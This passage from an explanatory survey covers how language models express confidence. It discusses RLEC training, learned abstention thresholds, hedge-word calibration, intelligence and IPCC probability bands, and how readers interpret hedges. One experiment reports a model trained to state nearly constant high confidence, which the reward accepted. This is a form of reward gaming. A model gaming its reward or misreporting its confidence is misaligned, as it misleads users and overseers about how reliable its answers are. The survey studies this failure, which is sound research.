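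*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to a step in the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. A reply's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

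Suppose a group has four right and four wrong replies.

| Threshold t | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −9 | −4 | 5 | +1 and −1 | +5 and −5 |

The penalty is nine times as large at 0.9, but the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the threshold's effect in any group with only two different rewards, including one that mixes wrong answers and abstentions. If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

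The threshold t still affects the advantages after the division only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With four right replies, two wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −0.30 at t = 0.5, which would discourage abstaining, and +0.42 at t = 0.9, which would encourage it. But such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 replies instead of 8 did not solve the problem.

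RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets) addresses this problem by leaving out the division. A few wrong answers at high thresholds can then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. This reduces the influence of the large penalties without changing which choice is best, because all rewards at a given threshold are multiplied by the same positive number.

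Experiments with parts of the method removed support the diagnosis. When the researchers put the division back, abstention rates at different thresholds became almost identical again. Keeping b at 1 throughout had a similar effect. At b = 1, the reward for a right answer is 1 higher than for a wrong answer at every threshold, so groups containing only those two outcomes again carry no information about t.

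A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the full method did respond to the threshold. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with three other methods, including Explicit Risk Thresholding, barely changed. The RLEC prompt included the required confidence but not the payoffs, so the model had learned from the rewards how to act on that number.

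At the highest threshold, though, accuracy averaged 81%, short of the required 90%. The model did much worse on the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, where its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target across the ten thresholds tested. It scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, and a 30-billion-parameter version did no better on that benchmark. Training had made the model respond to the threshold without giving it a good estimate of which facts it knew.

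The RLEC researchers also compared their method with RLCR plus code that withheld answers whose stated confidence was below t. Over all test questions, RLCR with this code earned more points per question than RLEC in the small model (0.235 against 0.214) and fewer in the large one (0.236 against 0.261). The results don't clearly favor training a model to decide when to abstain over training it to state its confidence and applying the threshold in code.

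Another of their measures, the average shortfall from the required accuracy, is 0.013 for RLEC and 0.090 for RLCR in the small model. Most of RLEC's advantage may come from treating complete abstention as a failure, because the measure counts accuracy as zero at any threshold where a model answers nothing. An RLCR model that abstained on everything at the 0.9 threshold and met every other target would have a shortfall of exactly 0.090 (0.9 divided by ten thresholds).

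RLEC allows finer control over abstention than RLCR. On competition mathematics, its abstention rate rose steadily as the threshold moved in steps of 0.01, including at thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95 that had not appeared in training. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so moving a band edge from 0.82 to 0.88 would have had no effect.

### Learning a threshold from examples

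Moon tried to teach a model to follow a confidence threshold by showing it examples of the right decision instead of using rewards. Moon recalibrated OLMo 3 7B's estimate of how likely its answer was to be true for each of 2,276 trivia questions. The training examples gave the answer if the recalibrated estimate was above the threshold and abstained if it was below. They covered thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

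The model learned to abstain at high thresholds but not to follow lower ones. It answered 17% of questions at t = 0.3, 31% at the stricter t = 0.5, and almost none at 0.75 and above. Only 3.3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so at that threshold the model had learned little more than to always abstain.

Training another copy at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave a more sensible pattern, with coverage falling from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. This copy also scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it wasn't trained on, but not at 0.75. It was trained on 50% more examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

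Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer about 93% of questions at t = 0.75, up from 1% and 5%. A model that had learned to compare its confidence with a threshold would have no reason to answer more questions when asked to be brief. Moon also found that the first version chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on a different model's estimates. The first version seems to have learned which questions are generally hard, rather than which ones it was likely to get wrong.

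Applying the threshold in code worked better for OLMo 3 than training it on four thresholds. At t = 0.6, the coded threshold earned 0.079 points per question and the trained copy earned 0.048. At t = 0.75, they earned 0.036 and about zero. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on two thresholds raised the payoff at the untrained threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, so the failure with OLMo 3 does not rule out learning from examples.

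Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state the recalibrated estimate as a number. In two of three training runs, the model ended up stating 29% for nearly every answer. Its calibration improved because its confidence had been close to 100%, but it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B learned to use 14 different values, and applying a threshold of 0.75 to them in code earned 0.074 points per question.

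### Learning words and numbers from repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues trained models on examples of hedge words instead of decisions, choosing each phrase by how well sampled answers agreed with one another. All the training questions came from PopQA, but OLMo2 13B was almost as faithful on two other question sets (0.76 and 0.77) as on PopQA (0.78). Its accuracy on PopQA fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

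When Eikema and colleagues trained the same model to predict the level of agreement as a number, its faithfulness was 0.81, close to its score with words. A word can therefore carry nearly as much of this information as a number if the model's training examples contain it.

Because the method needs no answer key, it is easy to apply to new questions, but training never penalises a wrong answer. A false answer that the model repeats every time still gets the label "certain", and would lose six marks under certainty-based marking.

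The lowest bands also produce odd replies. The trained model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its answers on PopQA, where it was usually wrong. In one example, it named Bryan Elsley as the director of the film *Two of Us* and said it was unlikely that he directed it, so its best guess read as a denial. An abstention zone would suit those questions better than a hedge.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how the choice of examples can remove all of a label's content. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, the researcher sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, counted how many were correct, and turned the count into a target between 5% and 95%. Counting correct answers requires an answer key, which measuring agreement between samples would not.

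The original plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. That removed nearly all the low confidence targets and left mostly examples with a target of 95%. The trained model then stated a very high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The training had rewarded the model for reporting a constant confidence, which a consistency reward would also accept.

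In a second attempt, which was not part of the original plan, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* kept all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points. Repeating the training with the targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each target to its question.

The model in effect learned to state two labels. It gave 5% to 494 of the 1,000 test answers and 95% to 498. The 5% answers were right 22% of the time, and the 95% answers 77%. Under the three-label rule, the 95% answers would be labeled "high", which means at least 80% accuracy and so slightly overstates theirs. Under certainty-based marking, they would earn an average of 1.08 marks at level 2 and 0.94 at level 3, so they belong at level 2.

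## What the words in a band mean, to models and to readers

Without an agreed definition, "likely" can cover most of the upper half of the probability scale. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggests that one reader might take the word to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

A published band rule gives each word an official numeric meaning. ICD 203, a 2015 directive, sets such a rule for US intelligence analysts. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reproduce its bands in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*.

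| Words | Band |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under this rule, between 55% and 80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. Anyone with a record of the results can check whether they do, and can check a model's "high" in the same way. The rule helps only if the answers given a word are right about as often as its band implies, and if readers understand the word as the rule defines it.

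### Counting correct answers behind each word

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model is right when it uses a given phrase. Seven models, including GPT-4o, answered questions from seven datasets and described their confidence in their own words, such as "fairly certain". The researchers used each phrase's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on another. The average error was 8.2 percentage points when both sets came from the same dataset and 17.7 when they came from different ones. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the average error was 16.6 points.

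The order of the phrases also changed between datasets. Rankings of the phrases by success rate had an average correlation of only 0.21 from one dataset to another. Noise could explain some of this instability, since the main analysis included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times. But the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses.

Much of the shift in success rates followed question difficulty. Where a model was less accurate overall, the answers it gave with a particular confidence phrase were also usually right less often, with an average correlation of 0.76. Signal detection theory predicts this for any word tied to a fixed threshold on the evidence scale. Stronger models were more consistent across datasets, with an error of 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 24.8 for Mistral-7B. All seven models date from 2024, so newer ones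 may do better.

None of these models was following a band rule. But a rule applied in code has the same weakness if the scores do not fall on harder questions, so developers have to audit each band by subject.

Suppose the invented model's 600 "high" answers are half history and half chemistry, with 270 of the history answers and 210 of the chemistry answers correct. The label passes overall because 80% of the answers are right, but it fails for chemistry, where only 70% are. With 300 chemistry answers, a shortfall of ten points is too large to be chance, but with 30 it easily could be.

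A label whose band has an upper edge can also understate accuracy. If "medium" means 60 to 79 and the "medium" answers in geography are right 92% of the time, the label leads readers to check answers that are mostly right.

A failed audit shows that the label's published meaning is false for that subject, but not why. The scores may have been too high all along, or users may have started asking harder questions. Raising the cutoff for "high" helps only if answers with higher scores are more accurate. It doesn't help if every chemistry answer scores 95, in which case the developer has to recalibrate chemistry separately. Passing an audit shows that the labels are calibrated, but not that they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

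Human experts have the same trouble. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the reports on matching CT scans, which show more detail. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection. A small language model extracted the diagnoses and certainty words from the reports, so extraction mistakes may explain some of the radiologists' apparent errors.

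The researchers also worked out which changes of wording would improve calibration. For example, they recommended that radiologists reporting on oedema replace some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may". A developer could relabel a model's answers subject by subject in the same way, although a short list of words allows only coarse corrections.

### Giving each phrase a value

Under a band, 56% and 79% are equally good examples of "likely", and 81% is not an example at all. Wang, Lam and colleagues instead represent a phrase as a spread of probabilities. "Maybe" could be a curve that peaks at 50%, with about 30% of its weight between 40% and 60% and 79% between 20% and 80%. When they calculate calibration error, they count each answer with that phrase partly towards every bin, in proportion to the curve's weight in that bin.

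They tested this on six language models, using 12 phrases and spreads that GPT-4o had proposed. Phrases were better calibrated than stated probabilities, mainly because they expressed less confidence. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.07 with phrases and 0.18 with numbers on science questions, and 0.22 and 0.52 on questions about common misconceptions. Most of the advantage disappeared after a standard recalibration of both formats, which left errors of 0.09 for phrases and 0.11 for numbers on the science questions, and 0.11 for both on the misconceptions.

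Spreads the model proposed also gave better calibration than spreads from a survey of people. A user who reads the phrases in their ordinary sense would therefore find them less well calibrated than these figures suggest.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fit the value of each hedging phrase directly to whether the answers containing it are correct. Their method, VOCAL, takes a model's hedged answers to questions with known answers and gives each phrase a value between 0 and 1, averaging the values when an answer contains several phrases. It then adjusts the values to predict correctness as well as possible, while keeping the values of similar phrases close together so that rare phrases do not get erratic ones.

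For comparison, the researchers compiled human values for 115 phrases from earlier surveys. These values gave an AUROC of 0.41 on GPT-4o's answers to school arithmetic questions, which is worse than chance because the more confident wording tended to go with the wrong answers. Fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on science questions, so models seem to use these phrases in somewhat similar ways.

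The paper's title refers to the value of 0.355 that VOCAL gave "very likely" in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, compared with 0.853 for people. "I think" got 0.710 and "likely" got 0. Reading these values as success rates would be a mistake, because GPT-4o was surely not wrong every time it wrote "likely". All eleven values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests some kind of rescaling. The order of the phrases is more believable, although it comes from one dataset and could depend on a few uses of a rare phrase.

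A model's confidence words can fail to match results because its estimate is bad or because it chose the wrong word for that estimate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated the choice of word by supplying the estimate. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions of an event, such as a flood, and asked for one of seven likelihood words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on how consistently stronger words went with higher probabilities. It moved from word to word in clean steps, chose the same word every time for the same input, and came within 8 points on average of the midpoints that experts assign to those words. Most of the other models, which were smaller, missed by 24 to 41 points. A band rule can therefore do little to improve word choice in a model like GPT-5.4, where the errors that matter are in the score.

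In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. People's values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% on average, and the models' to about 96%. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may expect a lower risk than the probability the model assigns to the word.

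The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Mistral-7B missed by 27, more than the 25 it would have averaged by always answering 50.

The probability a model assigns to a word like "likely" depends on the model and on the sentence. USC ISI's *When Probably Isn't Enough* reports that GPT-4 often took "likely" to mean about four-fifths, while people took it to mean two-thirds. Kejriwal (2026) describes a similar mismatch in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that prior knowledge affects a model's interpretation far more than a person's. A model gives the same "probably" a higher number when the statement agrees with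 its prior knowledge. This is a risk for any system that uses a second model to turn hedges into scores.

### A word alone, a table or a printed range

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether publishing the bands changes how people read the words. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the word. Another could click a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could see the range by hovering over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets beside it, as in "likely (55–80%)". Everyone gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the reports' writers meant.

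The researchers scored each reader's range by dividing its overlap with the official band by the total span the two cover together. Mandel and Irwin objected that this penalises readers for being more precise than the band. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75% agrees fully with the rule, but scores only 15/25, or 60%, because the official band is 25 points wide. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data using the share of the reader's range that falls inside the band, which gives that reader 100%.

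| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hover | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Word and range | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The printed range improved agreement by more than 30 points on either measure, while the table improved it by less than 10. One reason is that only 47% of the people with a link clicked on it. Those who clicked still reached an overlap of just 44% on the original measure, probably because they looked up only about two of the eight words.

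People who saw the range in brackets could do well by copying it, so their result shows that they noticed the definition, but not that they would make better decisions. Even so, 18% of their best estimates fell outside the range printed beside the word.

Results were similar but worse for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which attaches bands to the words in its climate reports. Wintle and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by David Budescu and colleagues that found 27% agreement when readers had a link to the IPCC's table and 40% when the range was in the sentence. Readers clicked the link one time in eight.

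Part of the difficulty is that the IPCC's bands overlap. "Likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%, so an event with a 95% chance is both. Many readers would assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which adapts the IPCC scale for European food safety, also reports that readers interpret extreme words too moderately, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones.

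Readers agree more on the meaning of some words than others. Wintle and colleagues' participants, given no context or definitions, put "likely" at 75% on average and "unlikely" at 22%, both inside the ICD 203 bands. When the words appeared in the intelligence statements, estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for the positive words, with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. A band rule is easier for readers to follow if it uses positive words and puts each one where most people already place it.

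These results suggest that a band rule does little to help readers if it exists only in a model's prompt. Even if the model follows the rule perfectly, a user who sees "likely" in the reply is in the same position as the group that saw the word alone. Users may also miss a definition on a help page, just as half the participants never opened the link.

### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

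A printed range can also be misread. Mandel and Irwin give the example of a report that an attack is "likely [55%–80%]". The brackets define the word "likely", but a reader may think the analyst estimated the chance of this attack at between 55% and 80%. The analyst might actually believe it is between 75% and 85%.

One solution is to print only a range, which can then describe the forecast itself. In a further experiment with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, Mandel and Irwin found better agreement with a range, with or without a word, than with words alone.

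The intelligence agencies and the IPCC both rate how well supported a judgement is on a separate scale from its likelihood. In the IPCC's reports, "confidence" runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The intelligence agencies' directive, ICD 203, bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

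An analyst may think an invasion unlikely because dozens of independent sources point that way, or because one informant said so. The probability could be 30% in both cases, but in the second a single new report might change it to 70%. A minister who knows this can wait for more information or pay for it, but can't learn it from the word "unlikely".

A single band rule merges the two scales, as the examples of the coin and the railway station showed. The labels add to the confusion. Under a band rule, "low confidence" means that the answer is probably wrong, while in an intelligence report it means that the sources are weak. Intelligence analysts can therefore judge an event very likely and still have low confidence in that judgment.

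Adding a second label to a model's answers would help only if the model could use it well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also tested whether models could choose among seven certainty phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", according to how tightly the simulated predictions clustered. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 for certainty, compared with 0.96 for likelihood, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Most models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data, and telling them the relevant statistics didn't help.

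The test was harsh, however. For an event with a 50% chance, the standard deviation of the predictions ranged only from about 2 to 7 points, and there is no convention for how certain a person should sound at either end of that range. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 under a different measure of spread. The low scores partly reflect that certainty words have no agreed scale for a model to learn.

### How people read a chatbot's hedges

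People read official statements in the intelligence and climate experiments, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) collected readings of chatbot wording. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and paid raters scored 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. The researchers kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the mean for the intended level, which left 12,762 of 50,000. The remaining ratings are useful for training a program to interpret hedges, but they leave out most of the disagreement to expect among a product's users.

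Tao, Yeh and colleagues used such a program to compare words with numbers in GPT-5-mini, which they had told to hedge when uncertain. On SimpleQA, where the model got about 20% of the questions right, its numbers were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.29 against 0.34 for its words. On an easier set, where it got nearly 60% right, its words were better calibrated (0.21 against 0.32), but its numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.60. A developer who tested only one of these sets could choose the wrong format for the other.

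Readers of different languages may also need different bands. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers in seven languages with hedges of four strengths. For each of 80 answers per language, up to ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 39 to 61 in English, 47 to 69 in Italian and 34 to 60 in Japanese.

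The differences between languages were largest for the weakest and strongest hedges, where language accounted for roughly 39% and 36% of the variation in ratings, compared with only 14% for moderate hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges higher than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest hedges lower. A company that translated "high" into Japanese and kept the band at 80 to 100 could give its Japanese users a weaker impression of the same score.

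With only seven to ten raters per language, a few individuals could account for part of the difference between languages. GPT-5 mini also wrote the hedges separately in each language, and native speakers had not checked all of them beforehand, so the Japanese ratings could be lower because the wording was weaker rather than because readers were more sceptical. The width of the ranges is harder to explain this way. Even in English, the average reader allowed 23 points between the lowest and highest confidence for one sentence, which is wider than the whole "medium" band of the three-label rule.

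### Scores on either side of an edge

If a rule has an edge at 80 and its top band runs to 100, scores of 79 and 81 get different labels, while 81 and 99 get the same one. In the human values that Duan and colleagues compiled, "likely" means 66% and "very likely" means 85%. For a reader who interprets the words this way, a rise in the score from 79 to 81 under the ICD 203 bands would raise the reader's estimate by about 20 points, while a rise from 81 to 94 would leave it unchanged.

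An analyst whose estimate runs from 75% to 85% has no correct word to choose, because the range covers parts of both "likely" and "very likely". Mandel and Irwin expect many analysts to pick the weaker word. A model's score near the boundary between two bands has the same problem, because rewording the prompt can move it by several points.

A reader who knows the bands loses only a little precision. If scores are spread evenly across a band and the reader assumes the midpoint, the average error is a quarter of the band's width, or 5 points for a band from 80 to 100. Readers who don't know the bands disagree with each other by much more. Narrower bands would reduce the error but need more words, and Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven.

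In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) match wording to confidence without fixed boundaries between bands. Their system calibrates a model's confidence, finds the hedging phrases whose spread of interpretations is closest to the result, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used for calibration. The researchers used language models instead of human readers to assign values to the phrases, so people might not notice such fine differences in wording.

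A simpler remedy is to print the score beside the label. A reader who sees "medium (79)" and "high (81)" can tell that the two answers are about equally reliable. A Canadian intelligence unit did something similar from 2004 to 2011, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts got used to the numbers after resisting them at first, partly out of concern that the numbers might look like scientific measurements. That concern is justified for a language model's scores unless the developer has calibrated them.
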